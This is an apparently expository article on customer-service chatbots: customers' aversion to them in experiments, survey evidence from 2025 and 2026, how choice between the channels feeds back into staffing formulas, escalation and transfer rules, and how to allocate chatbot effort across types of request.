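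Two smaller tests found no bias when only the label differed. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds with a "chatbot" and 20 with a "live agent", then picked one for another 40 seconds, and 49.6% picked the agent. In the other, 100 people chose whether to start with a chatbot or a live agent. The two processes were otherwise identical, each with a 50% chance that the first stage would fail and lead to a second, and 49% chose the agent. Samples this small could miss a bias of several percentage points, but they rule out a large one.

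Kagan and colleagues conclude that the word "chatbot" strengthens people's dislike of being transferred because they have come to associate chatbots with transfers, not because they mind software itself. If the researchers are right, the aversion should fade as chatbots fail less often.

Even a mild aversion can reverse a choice. In the model that Kagan and colleagues fitted to their data, customers multiply the unpleasantness of any time spent after a chatbot failure by a factor β. If a minute counts the same everywhere else, the customer chooses the chatbot when

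t + (1 − p) β (W + S) < W + S.

For the customer with the missing refund and a three-minute wait for an agent, the chatbot was 36 seconds faster on average, but the customer would still choose the agent if their β were above 1.14. With a β of 1.5, they would try the chatbot only if it resolved at least 58% of requests, rather than 37.5%.

### Adding a real person

Kagan and colleagues had used a progress bar labelled "Live Agent" to represent the agent, so they ran two more realistic versions with 177 new participants and short times. In the first, research assistants played the agents and typed to participants in a chat window. The chatbot's share of choices was seven percentage points lower than in the labelled version. In the second, participants had to hold down a button while the agent served them but only press keys occasionally for the chatbot, and the chatbot's share was ten points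 lower.

Kagan and colleagues attribute both drops to stronger algorithm aversion. This explanation is plausible for the live chat but less convincing for the button, which was supposed to make the agent feel more human. When the researchers asked other people to rate the two ways of waiting without any labels, 31% said holding the button felt more like a live agent and 42% said it felt more like a chatbot. Holding the button seemed human to most of those with an opinion only when the researchers added labels. Some participants may simply have found one long press less bothersome than a series of prompts.

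### Showing the average wait and admitting limits

If people avoid a faster chatbot partly because the average total time is hard to work out, a firm could work it out for them. Kagan and colleagues showed another group the average total time in each channel. This raised the share choosing the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when times were long, but made no detectable difference when they were short.

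The group that saw the averages faced the same waits and risks as in the main experiment, so some of the shortfall there must have come from misjudging the odds. But miscalculation is unlikely to explain the shortfall in the version without uncertainty, where participants only had to add up a few numbers.

The researchers also varied how the chatbot failed. In the labelled version, it said when it had no solution. For a new group, it always suggested a solution, right or wrong. When times were short, people chose the chatbot that admitted having no solution five to ten percentage points more often than the one that always suggested something, but there was no detectable difference when times were long.

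Kagan and colleagues suggest that people notice how a chatbot behaves when little time is at stake, but care more about speed when the wait is long. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the effect of candour disappears when the data for short and long times are combined. The evidence for showing average waits is stronger, because that effect was large with long times and remains in the combined data. The researchers estimated that candour and showing average waits, together with a shorter line for customers the chatbot failed to help, could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7%.

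*Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the paper, keeps the findings on both aversions, on longer waits and on realism. Its abstract mentions neither remedy, and its reference list no longer includes most of the research on openness that inspired the test of candour. The authors seem to have dropped the remedies, so a firm should try them on its own customers before counting on the savings.

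### Who benefits from the bot

Outside these experiments, whether an agent is labelled a bot or a human can matter a good deal. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) reports laboratory and field studies with real bots and human staff. People rated the service lower when it came from a bot, even when it was identical. They believed that the firm used bots to cut its costs at the customer's expense. The difference disappeared when the firm shared the savings through a discount. When the bot was clearly better than a human, people rated it higher.

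This doesn't necessarily contradict the tests in which the label made no difference, because Castelo and colleagues asked people to judge a service, while Kagan and colleagues asked them to choose one. The online task also involved no firm that could save money at participants' expense, so they had no such cost-cutting to resent.

Customer support is usually free, so a firm can't discount it, but it could offer customers a voucher for using the chatbot. In the earlier example of 100 customers with missing refunds, the chatbot saved at most $235, so the voucher would have to average less than $2.35 per customer for the firm to still save money. A shorter wait for a live agent when the chatbot fails might show customers just as clearly that they benefit too.

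Firms may be tempted not to disclose that they use a chatbot, because customers who distrust bots may buy less. *Machines versus Humans* measured the effect of disclosure on sales among more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

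A more recent experiment found a far smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes calls from a voice chatbot to 11,000 drivers on a truck-sharing platform. Drivers were around 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Interjections and filler words made it sound more human and increased the response rate, even when it had disclosed what it was.

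Neither figure is strong evidence about customer service. In both experiments the firm called the person, and someone who hung up on a salesman lost nothing they had wanted. A customer who contacts a firm about a missing refund will lose the money by giving up. The truck drivers are perhaps a little closer to that customer, since the calls brought them work, and this may be one reason disclosure put off fewer of them.

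Making a chatbot sound human can also backfire. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues combined records from an international telecommunications company with four experiments. Customers who were angry before the chat began were less satisfied, and thought less of the firm, when the chatbot was more humanlike. Filler words that help with a truck driver might therefore annoy a customer who is already angry about a late refund.

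### What customers say and do in 2025–2026

Chatbots have improved greatly since 2022, but few customers use the ones firms provide. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with a firm, compared with 8% in the winter of 2022–23 (Gartner, 2023). In the 2026 survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if one had been available. Part of the 42-point gap between willingness and use must come from firms that offered no chatbot, so the gap doesn't measure aversion to chatbots.

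Customers in the same survey were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT for their problem as the company's own chatbot. According to Gartner, use of such tools for service problems nearly doubled in a year. An outside tool can't pay a refund, but its provider has no stake in keeping the customer away from the firm's agents. This pattern fits the explanation of Castelo and colleagues better than it fits a general dislike of AI.

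Only 27% of the people Gartner asked said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If every failure counts as a bad experience and people do as they say, then of 100 customers who try a chatbot that resolves 45% of requests, 60 would be willing to use it again after one request and only 36 after two. If the chatbot resolved 90% of requests, 86 would still be willing after two. If a firm launches a weak chatbot and improves it later, many of its customers may never try the improved version.

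Most customers who prefer human agents say they would switch to a chatbot if it were good enough. *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* (Ballard) reports that 61% of customers prefer human agents, but 69% of that group would switch to self-service if it could fully resolve their issue. About 19% of all customers would therefore still want a human, which is close to the 16% who told Kagan and colleagues that they like dealing with one. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults in which 85% were at least somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved nine problems out of ten, though only 13.6% trusted today's AI with complex requests.

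Verint published Ballard's figures, and Parloa commissioned the American poll. Both companies sell customer service software, so they benefit if people believe that customers will accept a better product. People's answers about how they would use a hypothetical chatbot are also weak evidence of what they will do.

*Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey by another vendor, Twilio, in which 83% of Australians said they try to get past AI agents to a person. They spend an average of 101 seconds on this, more than the 63 seconds an AI interaction saves. This could still fit the assumption that customers minimise their time if the 63 seconds is an average over all requests. A customer with a difficult request who expects the chatbot to fail after three minutes can save time by spending 101 seconds to reach someone who can help.

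Customers also want to be able to reach a human. In Gartner's 2026 survey, 50% said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier, yet Gartner also found that 87% considered access to a human agent essential. People unwilling to use AI most often said that the option of switching to a human might change their minds. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 American adults, in which more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices.

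### From a forty-second task to a real dispute

One objection to the experiments is that participants had no real customer service problem to resolve. Choosing the faster channel saved them at most ten seconds on average, or 20 in the long version. Someone disputing a $400 charge may spend half an hour on it and cares far more about the money than the time.

Kagan and colleagues reply that customer service already takes place largely online and that real requests, like those in their task, are either resolved or not. This is a fair defence of the format, but the task left out the worst outcome. In the task, an agent always solved the problem when the chatbot failed, whereas in their own survey 13–17% of chatbot users never got a solution. Participants also didn't have to explain their case again after a transfer and had no reason to be angry.

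These omissions probably made the chatbot look better than it would in a real dispute. People also avoided the chatbot more when the times doubled and when a real person played the agent, which suggests that aversion is stronger outside the experiments. But an increase from 40 to 80 seconds is weak evidence of what happens at ten minutes. If the line is very long, even a customer who dislikes chatbots may try one first.

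Real customers also have to guess the chatbot's success rate, which participants in the experiment could see on screen. Someone who thinks a chatbot resolves 30% of requests, when it resolves 70%, will avoid it even if they have no aversion to chatbots. The remedy would then be to tell customers which requests the chatbot handles well. Participants who used chatbots in daily life did choose them more often, though perhaps they used them because they already liked them.

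The experiments are therefore good evidence that customers dislike being transferred, but a firm can't use them to predict how many of its own customers will choose the chatbot. It could find out by promising a random half of its customers a place near the front of the line for a live agent if the chatbot fails, then comparing how many in each half choose the chatbot.

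## How demand divides between the channels and how many agents remain

A chatbot takes work away from live agents only if customers choose it and it then succeeds. Suppose λ customers contact a firm each hour, a share s of them start with the chatbot, and the chatbot resolves a share p of the requests it receives. Agents then get λ(1 − s) requests from customers who went straight to them and λs(1 − p) from customers the chatbot failed to help. Added together, that is

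λ(1 − sp)

requests an hour. With 100 customers an hour, s = 0.6 and p = 0.5, 40 go straight to an agent, 60 try the chatbot, and 30 of those 60 need an agent afterwards. So 70 requests still reach a human, although most customers started with the chatbot.

Even a very good chatbot does little to reduce agents' workload if few people use it. If 7% of requests went to a chatbot, the share in Gartner's 2026 survey, agents would still handle 93 out of 100 requests even if the chatbot never failed.

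The p in the formula has to be the true success rate, not containment. With the true rate, the formula predicts that the earlier 100 customers with missing refunds will send 55 requests to the agents. A manager who used containment would plan for only 30.

### Why extra agents may not shorten the wait

The share s and the wait for an agent depend on each other. When the line is long, more customers choose the chatbot, which shortens the line and makes the agents attractive again.

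Take customers who care only about their average total time, and let everyone who needs an agent join the same line. As before, the wait is W minutes, the agent takes S minutes and the chatbot takes t. The chatbot is faster on average if W + S is more than t/p. These customers all face the same numbers, so if the wait is longer than t/p − S they all choose the chatbot, and if it is shorter they all choose an agent. Both channels stay in use only when

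W = t/p − S.

If the chatbot takes four minutes and succeeds half the time, and an agent takes six minutes, this wait is 4/0.5 − 6 = 2 minutes. Going straight to an agent then takes eight minutes, including the wait. Trying the chatbot first takes the same time on average, since it takes four minutes plus a 50% chance of another eight.

The table applies this to a firm with 100 customers an hour, using the Erlang C formula for the waits.

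| Agents on duty | Customers who start with the chatbot | Requests that reach agents per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 | 89% | 56 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 70% | 65 | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 50% | 75 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 31% | 84 | 2 minutes |
| 11 | 12% | 94 | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 0% | 100 | 1.3 minutes |

Raising the number of agents from seven to 11 does not shorten the wait, because each new agent leads about 19 more customers an hour to join the line instead of using the chatbot. The firm pays four more people, and the average customer still spends eight minutes. The only gain is that fewer customers go through a failed chatbot attempt, which takes 12 minutes in all.

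Improving the chatbot shortens the wait for an agent. If its success rate rises from 50% to 60%, the wait at which customers use both channels falls from two minutes to 40 seconds. With nine agents, the chatbot's share rises from 50% to 59%, and agents receive 65 requests an hour instead of 75. Once the chatbot resolves two thirds of requests, it is as fast as an agent with no line, so customers would save time with the chatbot whenever there is any wait for an agent.

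Real customers don't all switch channels at the same moment, because they rarely know the wait and many have settled habits. Jerath, Kumar and Netessine (2015), in *An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services*, studied 2,462 customers of an American health insurer who could either phone or use a website. Most were what the researchers call "web avoiders" or "web seekers". If chatbot customers are similarly divided, few of them are close to switching, so extra agents would mostly shorten the line.

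Customers who dislike being transferred put up with a longer line. If they count any time after a chatbot failure β times over, as in the model from the choice experiments, the wait at which both channels are in use becomes

W = t / (1 − (1 − p)β) − S.

A firm with nine agents that assumed its customers would simply minimise their time would expect half of them to use the chatbot and the rest to wait two minutes for an agent. With β = 1.2, only 40% would use the chatbot and the rest would wait four minutes. The abstract of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* describes a similar illustrative case, in which a firm that fails to anticipate these aversions makes poor decisions about staff and technology and has higher costs as a result.

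### The square-root rule

To turn requests into a number of agents, planners often use the square-root rule. If the offered load is R, the firm needs about

R + c√R

agents. The first term is the number of agents the work would keep busy all the time. The second is a margin for bad luck. When requests arrive at random and nobody has to wait, the number of customers being served at any moment varies around R with a standard deviation of √R, so c says how many standard deviations of slack the firm is paying for. A firm whose customers are impatient or valuable chooses a larger c.

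Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests an hour and each takes an agent six minutes. The load is 100, and with c = 1 the firm needs 110 agents. With that many agents, a little over a fifth of customers have to wait, and the average wait across all customers is about eight seconds. If a chatbot with s = 0.6 and p = 0.5 leaves 700 requests an hour for agents, the load is 70 and the firm needs 70 + √70, or about 78 agents.

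The square root makes little difference here. If the margin had shrunk in proportion to the load, the firm would have needed 77 agents instead of 78. The effect is a bit larger for small teams. At a load of 10, the rule gives 13 agents, and at a load of 7 it gives about 10, so a firm that loses 30% of its requests can cut only 23% of its team.

The example assumes the 60% share, but a firm can't count on it when waits are this short. If the wait for an agent is eight seconds, a chatbot that works half the time saves customers time only if it takes about three minutes or less. If a firm has a slow chatbot and plenty of agents, the chatbot may be used only by customers who would prefer it even if it saved them no time.

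The rule also assumes that an agent serves one customer at a time, but a chat agent may handle several conversations at once. *Routing and Staffing in Customer Service Chat Systems* develops staffing calculations for this case and finds that the number of agents a firm needs depends significantly on how much service times and customers' patience vary, as well as on their averages.

### When the chatbot takes the easy requests

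The cut from 110 agents to 78 assumes that the remaining requests still take six minutes each on average. If the chatbot takes the easier requests and the average time rises by 20%, to 7.2 minutes, the load is 84. The firm then needs about 93 agents, only 15% fewer than before, even though they handle 30% fewer requests.

A rise of 20% is an assumption, but it doesn't take an extreme chatbot to produce it. What leaves the agents' workload is the time they would have spent on the requests the chatbot resolves. If those requests would have taken an agent e minutes each, the remaining work is

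λ(S − spe)

minutes an hour. In the example, the average rises to 7.2 minutes if the 300 requests the chatbot resolves would have taken an agent 3.2 minutes each, about half the old average. Password resets and questions about where a parcel is could easily be that short.

The chatbot's failures can also add work for agents. Suppose the chatbot passes on 300 customers an hour, and each cold transfer adds a minute to the agent's work.

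| | Requests that reach agents per hour | Average handling time | Offered load | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 100 | 110 |
| Chatbot resolves 300 typical requests | 700 | 6 minutes | 70 | 78 |
| Chatbot resolves 300 easy requests | 700 | 7.2 minutes | 84 | 93 |
| The same, with an extra minute after each failure | 700 | 7.6 minutes | 89 | 98 |

The firm saves 12 agents instead of the 32 it expected. It could save more if the chatbot collected the order number and a description of the problem before the handover, because the handover might then save a minute instead of adding one.

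A firm can estimate e before it buys a chatbot. It already knows how long its agents spend on each type of request, so it can add up the minutes for the types the chatbot is supposed to handle. A forecast based on the number of requests will nearly always be too optimistic.

### What customers' reluctance costs in staff

Kagan and colleagues combined choice and staffing in one calculation, using the data from their experiments. They began with a model of how unpleasant each channel is. Going to an agent costs the customer

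c_line × W + c_agent × S

where the two c's are the unpleasantness of a second in line and a second with the agent. Going to the chatbot first costs

c_bot × t + (1 − p) × [c_nt + β(c_line × W + c_agent × S)].

The term in square brackets applies only if the chatbot fails. It is the agent channel's wait and service multiplied by β, plus a fixed annoyance c_nt if the chatbot offered a wrong solution instead of reporting that it had none.

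The model then adds a random element to each channel for everything it leaves out, such as mood or inattention. With the usual assumption about its shape, the share of customers who choose the chatbot is

1 / (1 + e^(chatbot cost − agent cost)).

This is called a logit share. It is 50% when the two channels are equally unpleasant and moves gradually towards 0% or 100% as one becomes more unpleasant than the other, so it avoids the sudden switch of the time-minimising model.

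The estimated cost per second was 0.137 for time in line and 0.171 for time with either the agent or the chatbot. The estimate of β was 1.23, which fell to 1.15 when participants could see the average total times. In the earlier example, where the chatbot succeeded 60% of the time and was four seconds faster on average, the estimates imply that 43% of people would choose it, or 48% if they saw the averages. If the chatbot never acknowledged that it had failed, the figure would be 38%, though this depends on the annoyance c_nt, the least certain of the estimates.

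To calculate staffing from the channel shares, Kagan and colleagues had to account for the same feedback as in the table of waits above. They picked a wait for the firm to promise, worked out how many customers would choose each channel at that wait, and added the customers the chatbot failed to help to the agents' queue. Then they calculated the agent capacity needed to deliver that wait. They assumed that staff costs are proportional to this capacity.

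The baseline was a firm that hid its chatbot's limits, showed customers no average times, and had everyone wait in one line. The researchers compared this baseline with each measure to help the chatbot, alone and all together, for chatbots that resolve 40%, 50% or 60% of requests.

Giving priority to customers whom the chatbot failed saved the most of any single measure. If they waited 10% less than customers who went straight to an agent, the firm could save up to 11.5–14.7% of its staffing cost, depending on the chatbot's success rate. (The paper's main text reverses the two waits, but a footnote gives them correctly.) All the measures together saved up to 19.7%.

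Even a 10% shorter wait can do this because the researchers kept the average wait for agents the same, so customers who skipped the chatbot had to wait longer. Priority therefore makes the chatbot more attractive and the direct route less attractive. In the time-minimising example, the direct line would settle at one minute instead of two if customers whom the four-minute chatbot failed reached an agent with no wait.

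The savings were largest at intermediate waits. Nearly everyone goes to an agent when the line is very short, whatever the firm does, and nearly everyone already tries the chatbot when the line is very long. The largest saving came with the chatbot that succeeded half the time, where customers were easiest to influence.

### The printed staffing formula

Kagan and colleagues treat the whole team as one fast server, whose speed μ stands for the number of agents. Requests arrive at random at a rate of λ_A, and each takes the same time, 1/μ. The average wait in line in such a system is

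W = λ_A / (2μ(μ − λ_A)).

To find the speed that delivers a given wait, multiply out to get 2μ² − 2λ_Aμ − λ_A/W = 0 and take the positive solution:

μ = (λ_A + √(λ_A² + 2λ_A/W)) / 2.

This is the formula in the paper, with one difference. Where the derivation has W, the wait in line, the paper has the total time in line and in service, which it calls T. The formula for a total time T would be

μ = (λ_A + 1/T + √(λ_A² + 1/T²)) / 2.

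The printed formula solves for the wait in line, although the text says it uses total time. This may only be an error in the write-up, but if the researchers did put total time into the formula, their firm has too few agents to keep its promise. Suppose seven requests reach the agents every 100 seconds, and the firm promises a 20-second wait followed by 20 seconds of service, or 40 seconds in total. The agents must be able to handle 9.0 requests per 100 seconds to keep that promise. Putting 40 seconds into the formula gives 8.1, about a tenth less, and customers would wait 40 seconds in line instead of 20.

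The percentage savings hardly change, because the same error affects both sides of the comparison. If the requests reaching agents fall from eight to seven per 100 seconds, the saving is 10.5% when the formula uses the wait and 11.2% when it uses the total time. Kagan and colleagues also report nearly identical results from a model with several separate agents.

A more serious doubt concerns the scale, because the estimates come from people choosing between waits of well under two minutes. They imply that customers are extremely sensitive to time. If a chatbot resolves half its requests and customers are split evenly between the channels, the model predicts that 96% would choose the chatbot after the wait in the shared line grew by one minute. Someone with a disputed bill is surely less responsive than that. The finding that priority beats information seems likely to hold up, since priority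 gives customers an actual benefit, but the 19.7% figure comes from a laboratory task and isn't reliable enough for a firm to use in a budget.

### Whether self-service brings in more requests

All these calculations hold λ fixed, so they assume the chatbot only redistributes requests that customers would have made anyway. But an easier channel may attract new requests. Someone who would never wait ten minutes to ask an agent about a $3 fee might well ask a chatbot. Dada and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting customers decide which channel to join "(if any)".

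The best evidence comes from earlier kinds of self-service. *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels* (Campbell and Frei, 2009) studies customers of a large American bank who signed up for online banking in 2006. The bank had promoted it partly to cut costs. The paper compares 40,027 customers who used online banking with an equal number who signed up but never used it, matched on their earlier behaviour.

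Online banking replaced some other self-service. The more active users made about 1.3 fewer transactions a month through cash machines and the automated phone line combined, and the whole drop came from the phone line. But they used branches and the call centre slightly more, and their total transactions rose substantially. Campbell and Frei estimate that the average cost of serving a customer went up as a result. Customers who banked online were more likely to stay with the bank over the next one to three years, so the bank may still have gained overall.

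About 90% of the online transactions were people looking at an account, which costs a bank almost nothing. Branch visits and calls, which matter for staffing, rose only slightly, and online banking may not have caused the rise. The two groups had similar trends before they signed up, but a change in someone's finances could lead them both to start banking online and to call more often.

*Determinants and Outcomes of Internet Banking Adoption* likewise finds that customers who adopt online banking make more transactions and are less likely to leave, but bring no short-run gain in profit. Rice Business describes research in which a bank's profits fell when customers used all four of its channels but rose markedly when they combined online banking with branches and card payments in shops.

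Health insurance offers a closer parallel to customer support, because people contact an insurer mainly with questions. At the insurer that Jerath and colleagues studied, customers registered for the website averaged 1.74 calls and 3.13 web visits a year, while other customers averaged 0.53 calls. Registered customers were a third of the total but made 64% of the calls, so a firm can have a popular website and still get most of its calls from the website's users. The website didn't necessarily cause these calls, since people who use their insurance a lot are more likely to register.

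Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, ran a field study at a health insurer to test whether using its website changed how often customers called. According to Jerath and colleagues, customers who used the site called less when the information it gave was structured and more when it was unstructured. A customer who looks up whether a claim has been paid has no reason to call, but one who reads a page of policy wording may come away with new questions.

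Jerath and colleagues cite 2006 industry estimates of $0.24 for a web visit and $5.50 for a phone call, so each extra call costs about as much as 23 extra visits.

None of these studies involved an AI chatbot, and there are reasons to expect a better result from one. A chatbot can explain the policy wording and, if the firm allows it, pay the refund, so it should leave fewer questions open than a web page. But it is also even easier to use, and a vague or wrong answer could send people to the phone, just as a confusing page did.

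New requests to the firm with 1,000 an hour would probably start with the chatbot, since the chatbot attracted them, and half would then reach an agent. If contacts rose by 10%, agents would get another 50 requests an hour. At 7.2 minutes each, these would raise the load from 84 to 90 and the number of agents needed from about 93 to about 99. If contacts rose by 27%, the firm would need 110 agents again and would also be paying for the chatbot.

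Some of the new requests would benefit the firm. A customer who used to give up on a missing refund and shop elsewhere may now ask for it and stay. In some of Dada and colleagues' examples, a firm that adds a chatbot has its agents give better service instead of reducing its staff.

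## When a request should pass to a more skilled worker

The staffing formulas assumed that live agents can resolve every request that reaches them, but in practice agents pass some on to more skilled colleagues. Agents waste an expert's time if they hand over easy problems, and they keep other customers waiting if they spend too long on a request before handing it over. A firm with a chatbot must similarly decide how much effort the AI should put into a request before a human takes over.

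### Which requests to attempt at all

The standard analysis of this problem originated in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003). In the paper's model, a gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem and either attempts it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve harder problems, and so should attempt problems up to a certain difficulty and refer the rest.

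The break-even formula for chatbots also shows when a junior agent should pass a request to an expert. If the junior agent's attempt costs $2, an expert costs $10 and a failed attempt costs an extra $1, the junior agent should attempt only requests with at least a 3/11, or 27%, chance of success.

The firm usually can't see how hard each request was or how able the agent is, so it has to use pay to influence which requests agents refer. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus for the right referral rate isn't always enough, and that the firm may also have to pay agents for the number of customers they serve. An agent who earns a bonus only for keeping referrals down can spend half an hour on a request they can't resolve while other customers wait. If some agents are more able than others, the firm can offer two pay schemes so that each kind of agent chooses a different one, or a single scheme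 that leads both kinds to make the right referral decisions.

In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2023) model how gatekeepers should respond to pay and congestion, then test in experiments whether people respond that way. A change to the incentives at a midsize American bank's call centre prompted the study.

In practice, gatekeepers respond to congestion. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, studied a maternity hospital where midwives could call in specialists. When midwives had more patients each, they gave fewer epidurals to women with uncomplicated labours and referred more patients to specialists.

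### Trying again, or a warm or cold transfer

If the obvious fix for a customer's internet connection hasn't worked, an agent can try the next fix, make a warm transfer to an expert or make a cold one. Dada and colleagues work out which option is best for the firm, assuming that the agent acts in the firm's interest.

In the model, the agent has a list of fixes to try in a set order. Each fix takes a known time and has a known chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. After each failure, the agent can see whether another customer is waiting and whether an expert is free. The basic version has no waiting room, so customers leave if the agent doesn't take them at once.

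The researchers solve this by dynamic programming. They start with the last fix on the list, which always works, and calculate what each situation is worth to the firm at that point. Then they work backwards one fix at a time, always choosing the action that leads to the most valuable situation. An agent whose shift ends during a request hands it to the next agent, so the best rule stays the same all day.

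To choose between the two kinds of transfer, the firm has to weigh the agent's time against the expert's. A cold transfer saves the agent's time but takes up more of the expert's. Let π be the profit the agent's work brings in per minute, before wages, which the firm pays in any case. The cold transfer is better when

π × (agent minutes saved) ≥ extra cost of the expert.

If a warm handover takes d minutes, the agent minutes saved are

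d − 1 + (1/a if no expert is free) + (1/q if a customer is waiting).

Here a is the chance that an expert is free in any given minute, and q is the chance that a customer arrives in any given minute. The average wait is therefore 1/a minutes for an expert and 1/q minutes for a new customer. If a customer is already waiting, a cold transfer lets the agent start on that customer immediately instead of waiting for another to arrive. The formula subtracts one minute because, with nobody waiting, the agent couldn't start on a new customer until the next minute.

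(The published paper has a sentence that reverses this comparison and prints a in place of q. The theorem after it is right, but the next one, which ranks the four situations, swaps its two cases.)

Suppose a warm handover takes three minutes, experts are free half the time, and a customer arrives every four minutes on average. The expert costs $4 after a warm transfer and $7 after a cold one. The agent's next fix takes ten minutes and is certain to work, and the agent's time is worth $0.60 a minute. The table adds the cost of the expert to the value of the agent's time, counted from the minute after the failed fix, which is when the agent would be ready after a cold transfer.

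| Situation | Try the next fix | Warm transfer | Cold transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting, expert free | $5.40 | **$5.20** | $7.00 |
| Nobody waiting, no expert free | **$5.40** | $6.40 | $7.00 |
| Customer waiting, expert free | $5.40 | $5.20 | **$4.60** |
| Customer waiting, no expert free | $5.40 | $6.40 | **$4.60** |

Each of the three actions is best in at least one situation. The cold transfer costs $2.40 less when a customer is waiting, because the agent avoids an average of four idle minutes. A cold transfer would be better than a warm one in all four situations if the agent's time were worth more than $1.50 a minute, and worse in all four if it were worth less than about $0.38 a minute.

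This calculation leaves out customers' preference for warm transfers, because it assumes the firm earns the same from a customer either way. In *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, an earlier version of the paper, survey respondents gave warm transfers an average of 3.80 out of 5 and cold ones 2.53. If each cold transfer in the example cost the firm just $1 in future business, cold transfers would no longer be the best choice in any row of the table.

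### Rules simple enough to follow

With four situations and three possible actions in each, there are 81 possible rules for what to do after a given failure. Dada and colleagues prove that only 11 of them can be best. For example, a waiting customer makes a cold transfer more attractive but doesn't affect the value of the other two actions. So if the agent should try again while a customer is waiting, the agent should also try again when nobody is. Similarly, if a cold transfer is best when an expert is free, it is also best when none is, because only the warm transfer gets worse.

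For any particular firm, at most four of the 11 rules remain. In the example, they are:

- always try the next fix;
- try the next fix unless a customer is waiting, and then transfer cold;
- follow the table;
- always transfer, cold if a customer is waiting and warm if not.

The best of these can still change from one failed fix to the next, which would be a lot for an agent to remember. A threshold rule is easier. For each of the four situations, it sets a number of attempts after which the agent always transfers. The researchers compared threshold rules with the true optimum in 1.2 million randomly generated cases for each length of list:

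| Fixes on the list | Cases where a threshold rule was best | Average loss of profit | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.005% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 0.006% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 95.6% | 0.005% | 1.6% |

A threshold rule can fail if the list of fixes is in a bad order. Suppose the third fix takes half an hour and rarely works, while the fourth takes a minute and usually works. If a customer is waiting after the second fix fails, the agent should transfer the request. But if nobody was waiting then and the agent has already tried the third fix without success, the agent should try the fourth, even if a customer has since arrived.

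A firm can largely avoid this by ordering the fixes by their time divided by their chance of success, lowest first. Dada and colleagues prove that a threshold rule is then always best in a simpler case, with only one kind of transfer and no view of the line. Restarting a router, which takes two minutes and works 40% of the time, has a ratio of 5. Reinstalling software, which takes 15 minutes and works half the time, has a ratio of 30 and should come later.

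### When customers can wait in line

Assuming that customers leave whenever the agent is busy makes fast transfers look better than they would in most call centres, so Dada and colleagues also study an agent with a waiting room for six customers. To keep the calculation manageable, they allow only cold transfers and two fixes. The first takes two periods and works half the time, and the second takes six and always works. Each resolved request earns the firm 100, but the expert also costs 100, so the firm earns nothing from a transferred customer and benefits only because the agent is free to help someone else.

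An agent who never transfers spends an average of five periods on each customer and earns 100 from each, or at most 20 per period. An agent who always transfers after the first failure spends two periods and earns an average of 50, or up to 25 per period. Transferring is therefore better when the line is always full. When customers are scarce, the agent has time for both fixes and should try both. Of these two extreme rules, always transferring earns more once the chance of a customer arriving in each period passes 40%.

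Over most of the range in between, the best rule depends on the length of the line. Averaged over all arrival rates, the most profitable rule was to transfer when the room was at least half full, with three or more customers waiting. It earned nearly as much as using the best rule for each arrival rate.

This is convenient for a firm whose traffic changes during the day, because it can give agents one rule and not have to change it. But the researchers tested the rule with only one set of costs and times. A firm with cheaper experts should probably transfer sooner, because each transfer would cost it less.

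The rule for a chatbot is simpler. It tries every fix it knows and then makes a cold transfer, because its time costs the firm almost nothing in this model and it can't make warm transfers. The chatbot also leaves fewer customers waiting for agents, which can make it profitable for agents to finish more requests themselves. However, customers who end up needing a human have to sit through every failed attempt first. Chatbots that run on large language models also cost more the longer they work on a request, so the firm has to decide which requests are worth the expense.

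### Which requests deserve the most AI effort

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a firm that chooses how much to spend on the chatbot for each type of request. More spending could mean a stronger model or more computing time. One request arrives in each time slot, and a share λₖ of requests are of type k. The firm chooses an effort cₖ between 0 and 1, and the chatbot resolves the request with probability pₖcₖ. If it fails, the request joins the line for a single human agent, who has probability μₖ of finishing a type k request in each slot spent on it and so needs 1/μₖ slots on average.

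The firm wants to spend as little as possible on the chatbot without giving the human more work than one person can do. It minimises the total effort, the sum of λₖcₖ over all types, while keeping the human's workload, the sum of

λₖ(1 − pₖcₖ) / μₖ,

at or below one.

One unit of effort on a request of type k resolves it with probability pₖ, which saves the human 1/μₖ slots. So each unit of effort saves an average of

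pₖ / μₖ

slots of human time. The firm should therefore rank the types by this ratio and put full effort into the first, then the second, and so on until the human can cope with the rest.

Suppose 70% of requests are type A and 30% are type B. At full effort, the chatbot resolves 80% of A requests and 30% of B requests. The human finishes an A request with probability 0.5 per slot and a B request with probability 0.4, so A requests take 2 slots on average and B requests take 2.5. Without the chatbot, the workload would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 2.15, more than twice what one person can handle.

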